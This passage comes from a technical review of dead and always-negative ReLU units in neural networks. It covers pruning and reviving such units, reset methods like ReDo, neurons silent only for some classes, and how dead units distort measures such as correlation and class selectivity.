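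| Optimiser | Neurons removed | Weights removed | Accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 0% | 74.98% | – |
| Adam | 61.83% | 80.13% | 71.52% | 68.67% |
| Adam | 74.1% | 89.93% | 66.34% | 64.20% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 53.50% | 79.43% | 72.21% | 71.45% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 68.51% | 89.73% | 67.76% | 67.04% |

The paper lists the same full-network accuracy for both optimisers, so one of the comparisons with the full network may mix them.

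The loss of 3 to 9 points doesn't contradict the deletion test, because the penalty changes the network before any neuron is deleted. To isolate the effect of deletion, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained networks on small photographs with and without deleting dead neurons during training. Accuracy was almost the same at similar sparsity, even under gradient descent with momentum, where about a quarter of the dead neurons would otherwise have revived. Those revivals therefore seem to have contributed little.

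Removing neurons that are negative across a large batch changes the outputs of a network with Leaky ReLU. In tests on such networks, the method still beat the other methods under Adam and matched them under gradient descent with momentum. However, the networks kept training after each removal, so later layers could adapt to losing any information in the negative values.

### Opening a unit in a trained network

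Reviving a neuron by letting its negative values pass through the ReLU leaves its weights unchanged. But the later layers never learned to use those values, so accuracy can fall even if the neuron perfectly separates inputs that contain the concept from inputs that don't.

Suppose the next layer classifies a photograph as striped when this score is above zero:

score = B − 1.5 + uA

B is unit B's output, which is 1 for plain photographs and 2 for striped ones. While unit A is silent, plain photographs score −0.5 and striped ones score 0.5, and every answer is right. Letting unit A's negative values through adds −3u to the score for plain photographs and −u to the score for striped ones. The effect therefore depends on the leftover weight u and on whether the analyst subtracts unit A's mean of −2 to remove the constant shift.

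| Change to unit A | Score, plain | Score, striped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | −0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Opened, u = 1 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Opened with the mean subtracted, u = 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Opened with the mean subtracted, u = −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0% |

Unit A holds the same information in every row. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100 percent because the outgoing weight and the shift vary, and neither depends on whether the concept is present.

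Retraining the later layers is a fairer test. The analyst freezes the opened layer and everything before it, then trains the rest of the network on the original task. In the second row, for instance, training can correct every answer just by adding 2 to the score's constant.

The retrained network needs two controls. One retrains the same later layers for equally long with the units closed, because extra training may help on its own. The other opens the units but, as in the probe comparisons, gives each example the values from another, randomly chosen example. A gain over both controls shows that the network can use the units' values for its task. If there is no gain, the units' values may still contain the concept, because the task may not need it or the live units may already provide it. A retrained probe tests more directly for one named concept.

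### Shifting the threshold or resetting the weights

You can also revive a unit by adding a constant to its pre-activation, which leaves the concept gap before the ReLU unchanged. Adding 2 to unit A gives −1 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 1. Adding 3 gives 0 and 2, so the whole gap passes through. The unit also gets a gradient again on the examples where it fires, so its direction may change if training continues.

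Resetting the incoming weights immediately destroys the old direction. If unit A's weights of 2 and −1 become 0.3 and 0.8, its gap falls from 2 to 0.3, and the new value is due to chance. Any later improvement shows that the network benefited from another trainable unit, not that the old weights had captured anything.

### Leaky ReLU in networks trained for selectivity

Using an activation function without a zero slope from the beginning of training tests whether dead units are the cause of a network's poor performance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, ran this test in image classifiers that they had trained to have highly class-selective units. Their selectivity index is

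(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean output for all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. They added the average index to the training objective with a weight α, so a positive α rewards selectivity.

In ResNet20, a small image classifier, a higher α lowered accuracy and produced more dead units. The dead units could have caused the drop in accuracy by reducing the network's capacity, so Leavitt and Morcos repeated the training with leaky ReLUs. This eliminated the dead units at every slope they tried, but accuracy still collapsed at high α. The largest slope helped only a little.

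Results from a second network support the conclusion that dead units weren't the main cause of the accuracy loss. ResNet18, trained on a different set of photographs, did not develop the dead-unit problem, yet its accuracy fell from about 52 percent without the reward to about 25 percent at α = 5.

Some units may still have been negative on every example, even though the count of dead units dropped to zero. Such a unit outputs small negative numbers in a leaky network, so a rule that looks for constant zero output no longer counts it. The leaky networks were also trained from scratch, so the experiment does not show what the dead units in the original networks contained.

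Leavitt and Morcos warn that if several units encode the same property, deleting one has little effect, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that the property is unimportant. Deleting an always-negative unit has no effect at all, whatever property it encodes.

### Resetting dormant units in game-playing agents

In 2023, Sokar and colleagues introduced ReDo (recycling dormant neurons) for reinforcement learning agents. At regular intervals, ReDo finds the units whose dormancy score is below a threshold, redraws their incoming weights from the distribution used at initialization and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If the threshold is zero, the reset doesn't change the network's outputs. In the next update, the outgoing weights get a gradient if the unit now fires, but the incoming weights get none because the outgoing weights are still zero. Both can learn once the outgoing weights are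 no longer zero.

"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested ReDo, which resets dormant units during training, on 17 Atari games with five runs per game. When the agent made more training updates per game step, its performance collapsed without resets and improved with them. In a separate experiment, pruning the dormant units did not hurt the agent. The two results are compatible because the agent had no use for the dormant units but could use them once they were reset.

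Changing training targets seemed to be the main cause of dormancy. The number of dormant units in an image classifier fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time Sokar and colleagues reshuffled them.

### What later work found about resets

Later studies found that ReDo can reset the wrong units. Liu and colleagues tested it on an agent that controls a simulated dog from images, using a network with residual connections and normalisation. ReDo did not restore the agent's ability to learn. It reset many units that still had large gradients and missed others whose gradients had shrunk. Learning improved when they reset units with small gradients instead, and on older architectures this method worked about as well as ReDo.

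*PRIME* (2026), a study of controllers for drones that provide emergency communications, found the same mismatch. In three of four hidden layers, more units were dormant than had small gradients, so the paper proposes resetting only units that meet both conditions. Its dormancy threshold was half the layer's average output, so many units that fire counted as dormant. In a plain ReLU network, a unit that is always negative before the ReLU meets both conditions.

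Resets do not always reduce the number of dormant units either. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), ReDo kept the dormant fraction near zero in agents that learned a series of changing tasks. But in *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026), an image classifier that gradually learned 100 classes ended with 62.3 percent of its units dormant with ReDo, compared with 50.0 percent in the untreated network, and it was less accurate. In a series of two-class tasks, ReDo removed most of the nearly silent units, but many units then fired on 75 to 95 percent of examples, which made them almost linear. The network was also less accurate than with the other remedies.

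Robine and colleagues shift thresholds instead of resetting weights. After each batch, their method raises a unit's pre-activation by 0.001 if the unit fires too rarely and lowers it by 0.001 if it fires too often. A unit whose largest pre-activation is −1 needs about 1,000 batches before it fires, unless its weights or inputs change in the meantime. A target firing rate of 50 percent worked best, and on the 100-class task it outperformed even reinitialising the whole network whenever new classes arrived.

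These gains can't be attributed to concepts in dead units, because the method adjusts every unit, including those that fire too often, and training continues to change the weights. On the two-class tasks, the method raised accuracy by 0.99 points even in networks with few dead units to revive, because batch normalisation and a weight penalty had already prevented most of the collapse.

Units may have been useful even if accuracy stays stable after they are replaced. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that continually replaces units with new ones derived from successful units. Within 200 tasks, between half and three quarters of the most useful third of units died, yet the network kept its accuracy. The paper suggests that the replacements inherited enough from their parent units to take over.

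### When more live units help

Keeping units responsive seems to matter most when the data keep changing. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* compares activation functions on the same 100 classes of photographs, presented either all together or in stages. When the classes were presented together, ReLU reached 72.11 percent accuracy and Leaky ReLU reached 72.00 percent. In stages, ReLU reached 24.41 percent, Leaky ReLU 28.57 percent, and a version of Leaky ReLU with randomly varying slopes 32.95 percent. The best slopes for negative values were between about 0.6 and 0.9. Steeper slopes left few dead units but made training unstable.

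Even on fixed data, reviving inactive units can help if inactivity is severe, but eliminating inactivity does not guarantee a better network. Hekal and colleagues redrew the weights of inactive units in networks whose activation function is non-zero only within a band. In one version with a narrow band, this cut the inactive fraction from 26.9 percent to zero and raised image quality from 26.62 to 34.26 decibels. In another version, a different way of redrawing the weights cut the inactive fraction from 68.2 percent to zero but lowered image quality from 25.46 to 23.44 decibels.

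Norton found a similar mismatch in Breakout. Dividing one layer's learning rate by 49 kept more of its units alive, but the agents scored lower, possibly because they learned more slowly. In an image classifier, layer normalisation just before the ReLU kept 250 of 256 units alive, compared with 7 without it. However, it also makes each unit's normalised value depend on the other units, so a silent unit's incoming weights must be kept even if the unit is later removed.

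| Intervention | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the unit's output after the ReLU | Is the unit silent on this dataset? | Gives the same result whether or not the unit holds the concept; can miss firing if the outgoing weights are tiny |
| Rebuild the network without the unit | Can the unit go without changing the outputs on this dataset? | Normalisation across units can change the outputs even if the count is right; new data may activate the unit |
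| Prune units as they die in training | Does the network need those units later? | The penalty that kills the units can lower accuracy by itself |
| Open the unit and change nothing else | How does the trained network respond to the unit's negative values? | Accuracy can fall however clearly the unit separates the concept |
| Open the unit and retrain the later layers | Can the network use those values for its task? | Extra training may help by itself; there may be no gain if live units already provide the concept |
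| Shift the unit's threshold | Is the unit's existing direction useful once it fires? | Further training changes the direction |
| Reset the incoming weights | Can the network use another trainable unit? | The old direction is gone, so a gain is not evidence about the concept |
| Train with leaky ReLU from the start | Did dead units cause the poor performance? | Creates a different network, in which units can stay negative without counting as dead |

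## Neurons silent for only some classes, and measures that silent neurons distort

A unit can be below zero on every example of one class and still fire on examples of another. The zero output of such a selectively silent unit carries information about the class, so deleting the unit can change the network's answers. Deleting a unit that is negative on every example in a dataset cannot change the answers on that dataset. An analyst who counts silent units on only one class, or on a dataset that lacks a class, will mistake selectively silent units for always-negative ones.

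### Two units and two classes

Let the classes be plain and striped photographs. Unit A is the always-negative unit from the earlier examples, and unit E is selectively silent.

| | Plain | Striped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A before the ReLU | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Unit A after the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit E before the ReLU | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Unit E after the ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU shrinks unit E's gap from 3 to 1, but a probe on its output still classifies every photograph correctly. Both units output zero on every plain photograph, so a count made on that class alone would list both as dead. Deleting them would change nothing for plain photographs but would remove a perfect detector of stripes.

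Random sampling can cause the same mistake if a class is rare. If one example in 100 belongs to a class, a sample of 300 independent examples has a 5 percent chance of missing it. Every unit that fires only on that class would then count as always negative. To avoid this, the analyst can keep a separate running maximum for each class. A unit is always negative only if all its class maxima are at or below zero.

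Silence on a single example is even weaker evidence that a neuron is always silent. *Sharing Matters* (2024) examines language models at the last token of each prompt. In a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons that were inactive on one example were inactive on every example.

### Why training silences units for whole classes

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that, in a simple setting, training produces neurons that are silent for only some classes. The network has one hidden layer, no biases and very small starting weights, and it is trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Any two inputs must have a positive inner product if they share a class and a negative one if they do not.

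With two classes, every unit eventually does one of three things:

- It fires on all examples of the first class and on none of the second.
- It fires on all examples of the second class and on none of the first.
- It is at or below zero on every example.

Early in training, a unit's weight vector turns towards the average input of one class, and the sign of its outgoing weight determines which class. Once the vector is close to that average, its inner product is positive with inputs from that class and negative with inputs from the other. Some vectors instead reach a direction in which the unit is negative on all the data, so their gradient is zero and they stop moving.

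For example, let striped photographs have the input (2, 1) and plain ones (−2, 1). Their inner product is negative (−3), as the proof requires. A unit with weights (2, 1) has a pre-activation of 5 on striped photographs and −3 on plain ones, so it is selectively silent. A unit with weights (0.25, −1) has pre-activations of −0.5 and −1.5, so it is always negative, with a concept gap of 1. The proof determines the final direction of the selectively silent units' weights, but an always-negative unit's weights depend on where they were when they stopped changing.

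For more than two classes, Min and colleagues need stronger assumptions, including starting weights that favour one class. Each unit then ends up firing for exactly one class, so in a task with 100 classes it would be silent for the other 99.

### Dead units per class in deeper networks

In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto measure selective silence in larger networks. They trained image classifiers with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units on four datasets, with ten runs per dataset. The table gives percentages of the units in the last hidden layer, and the first three columns are averages over classes.

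| Dataset | Dead for a class, before training | Partway through | Late in training | Dead for some classes, alive for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19% | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 10% | 29% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 3% | 24% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 6% | 56% | over 99.9% |

The paper first describes dead units as units that never activate for any sample, but it counts units that are dead for one class. The two measures differ most on CIFAR-100, where an average of 2,278 of the 4,096 units were dead for a given class. However, 4,095 units fired for at least one class, so at most one was always negative.

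On MNIST, the published figures give only an upper limit on the number of always-negative units. With 1,058 dead units per class, there are 10,580 pairs of a class and a unit dead for it. A unit that is dead for all ten classes appears in ten pairs, and each of the 2,446 selectively silent units appears in at least one. So at most (10,580 − 2,446)/10, or 813 units, can be always negative, which is 20 percent of the layer.

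The late rise in these counts coincides with neural collapse, in which the last layer's outputs for each class cluster around the class average. If a class's examples produce nearly the same values, a unit that is silent on one of them is probably silent on the rest. The number of units dead for a class then approaches the number silent on a typical image. The 56 percent on CIFAR-100 is therefore not evidence that more than half the layer is wasted.

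### How dead units inflated a distance between classes

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found these units while investigating why a measure of the distance between classes had grown. For each class, they computed the absolute correlation between the outputs of every pair of units. They then joined all the units into a tree using the strongest correlations and sorted the tree's correlations into a list. The distance between two classes is the average squared difference between their lists.

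A unit that is dead for a class has a constant output, so its correlations for that class are undefined. The study sets them to zero, so each dead unit adds a zero to the list. Suppose a layer has five units and all the correlations in its tree are 0.8 for one class, giving the list (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8). If two units are dead for another class and the other three are as strongly correlated as before, the second list is (0, 0, 0.8, 0.8). The distance between the lists is 0.32, all of it due to the dead units.

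In the trained networks, ranking pairs of classes by the difference in their number of dead units gave almost the same order as ranking them by distance. The Spearman correlation between the two quantities rose from 0.12 to 0.65 at the start of training to 0.94 to 0.99 late in training.

To correct for this, the study repeated the measurement using only units dead for fewer than 20 percent of the classes. The table shows the final distance as a multiple of its value before training.

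| Dataset | All units | Corrected set | Units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2,577 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 5.9 | 2,232 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2,624 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.3 | 11 | 161 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correction removed most or all of the net growth. The distance still fell early in training and rose again later, so Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto conclude that something besides dead units contributes to the late rise. The CIFAR-100 result is less reliable because the correction left so few units.

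The correction is also incomplete, because with ten classes it keeps units that are dead for one of them. After the correction, the correlation between distance and the difference in dead units still reached 0.98 on one dataset. A stricter test would compare each pair of classes using only units that fire for both. One could also compute the correlations from pre-activations, which usually still vary when the output is constant.

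The study does not establish that neural collapse causes units to go silent for whole classes. The two developed over the same period of training, so a third factor could have caused both. All the networks used ReLU and the same loss, and the experiments did not vary the weight decay or the number of examples. The proof by Min and colleagues makes a link plausible, but it covers much simpler networks and a different loss.

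### Classifying images from silence alone

The pattern of silent and firing units can identify a class even without the sizes of the outputs. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, recorded only whether each unit was on or off for an image. They then classified handwritten digits by comparing these patterns with those of labelled images. Accuracy ranged from 98.59 to 99.49 percent across five networks. An always-negative unit adds the same zero to every pattern, so it could not have helped tell the digits apart.

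*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how to use such patterns to detect abnormal inputs. For each class, the method selects neurons whose pre-activations are always positive or always negative, and stores a bound for each. It flags a new input if too many of these neurons are outside their bounds. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) defines a similar pattern as two sets of neurons, one activated and one deactivated, so that verification tools can check its properties.

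An always-negative unit would be in the silent set for every class, so it cannot help distinguish the classes. If it fires on a new input, that input differs in some way from everything in the dataset.

### Concepts that push a unit down

A concept can also silence a neuron that otherwise fires. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. In their construction, a negative weight connects the neuron to one that detects the concept, and a positive contribution makes the neuron fire when the concept is missing. This contribution can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or the bias.

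For example, let unit F have the pre-activation 3 − 4c, where c is 1 for striped photographs and 0 for plain ones. It outputs 3 for plain photographs and 0 for striped ones. An analyst who looks only at the photographs that activate it most will see plain ones, with nothing to suggest that stripes matter. If the bias were −1 instead of 3, the pre-activation would be −1 for plain photographs and −5 for striped ones. The concept gap would still be −4, but the unit would always be negative, so it would output 0 for both and could not indicate the absence of stripes.

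Hesse and colleagues therefore also search for inputs that make the pre-activation as low as possible. The search must use values from before the ReLU, because a strongly suppressed unit and one that merely fails to fire both output zero after the ReLU.

They tested this on classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a corner of each. The table gives the average activation over all channels.

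| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random ones, so covering part of the image does not explain the drop. With 64-by-64-pixel patches, the average activations fell below zero. The suppression was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. But a channel with random weights would also have some patches that lower its activation, so these counts alone do not show that the networks learned to use absences.

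Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-50's answers. They found the most important channel for each correctly classified image and pasted the channel's eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed the answer for 84 percent of images, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But the patches also show objects, which can activate other neurons. When the patches were allowed only to lower activations, they changed the answer for 8.2 percent of images, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches. Suppression therefore affects some answers, but most of the changes in the first test depended on activations that the patches raised.

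Correcting how a model uses a feature's presence, but not its absence, can leave a bias in place. In one experiment, every benign skin lesion in the training images had a coloured patch beside it, and no malignant one did. Hesse and colleagues first trained a model not to use the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, and it recognised only 17 percent of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. Penalising both uses of the patch raised this to 43 percent. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77 to 81 percent, matching a model trained on unbiased data.

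### Measures that fail on a constant zero

Several common measures divide by a quantity that is zero for a dead unit, so the result depends on how the analyst or the software handles division by zero.

**Correlation** divides the covariance of two units by the product of their standard deviations. If one unit always outputs zero, its standard deviation and its covariance with the other unit are both zero, so the correlation is undefined (0/0). Setting it to zero treats the dead unit as unrelated to every other unit, which inflated the distances between classes. Leaving out undefined values avoids this, but the results for different classes may then be based on different sets of units.

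**The class selectivity index** is (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is a unit's mean output for its strongest class and μ_rest is its mean for the other classes. Both means are zero for a dead unit, so the index is 0/0. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) gives dead units an index of 0. Leavitt and Morcos add 0.0000001 to the denominator, which also makes the index 0.

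A selectivity index of 0 normally means that a unit fires equally for all classes. Giving dead units an index of 0 makes a layer look less selective than its live units are. If six live units each have an index of 0.5 and four units are dead, the average is 0.3 with the dead units and 0.5 without them. This affected ResNet20, the classifier that Leavitt and Morcos trained with a reward for selectivity. At high rewards, average selectivity rose consistently only after they removed the dead units from the calculation.

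The index requires non-negative values, so using pre-activations does not fix it. For unit A, with means of −3 and −1, the formula gives 2/(−4) = −0.5, which is outside the index's range of 0 to 1. When Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity in networks with leaky ReLUs, they subtracted the minimum activation to make all values non-negative. Doing the same for unit A gives means of 0 and 2 and an index of 1.

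However, the corrected index depends heavily on the lowest value. If a single plain photograph in a very large dataset gave −13, the shifted means would be about 10 and 12, and the index would fall to 0.09. Dividing the concept gap by the standard deviation works better for pre-activations, because it needs no shift and one extreme value in a large dataset affects it much less.

A unit's **activation signature** records which examples turn it on, so every dead unit's signature is all zeros. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* compares signatures using the Jaccard index, the number of examples on which both units fire divided by the number on which at least one does. For two dead units the index is also 0/0, and the paper suggests setting it to 1 because their signatures are identical.

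That convention can make unrelated layers look similar. If two 100-unit layers each have 40 dead units, matching the dead units with one another produces 40 perfect matches, regardless of how similar the other units are. The paper avoids this by excluding dead units from the comparison.

Units with identical signatures can also have dissimilar pre-activations. Unit A is at −3 on plain photographs and −1 on striped ones, and another unit could have these values reversed. Both are always silent, so their Jaccard index is 1 by convention, but the correlation between their pre-activations is −1.

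For any of these measures, an analyst should report the result with and without dead units, how many units were excluded, and what value was assigned to undefined cases. The report should also name the dataset's classes and state whether "dead" means silent for one class or for all of them. For the ten-unit layer above, the report could say: "Mean selectivity was 0.30 with the four dead units set to 0, and 0.50 without them. Dead units had no positive pre-activation on any test image from any of the ten classes."
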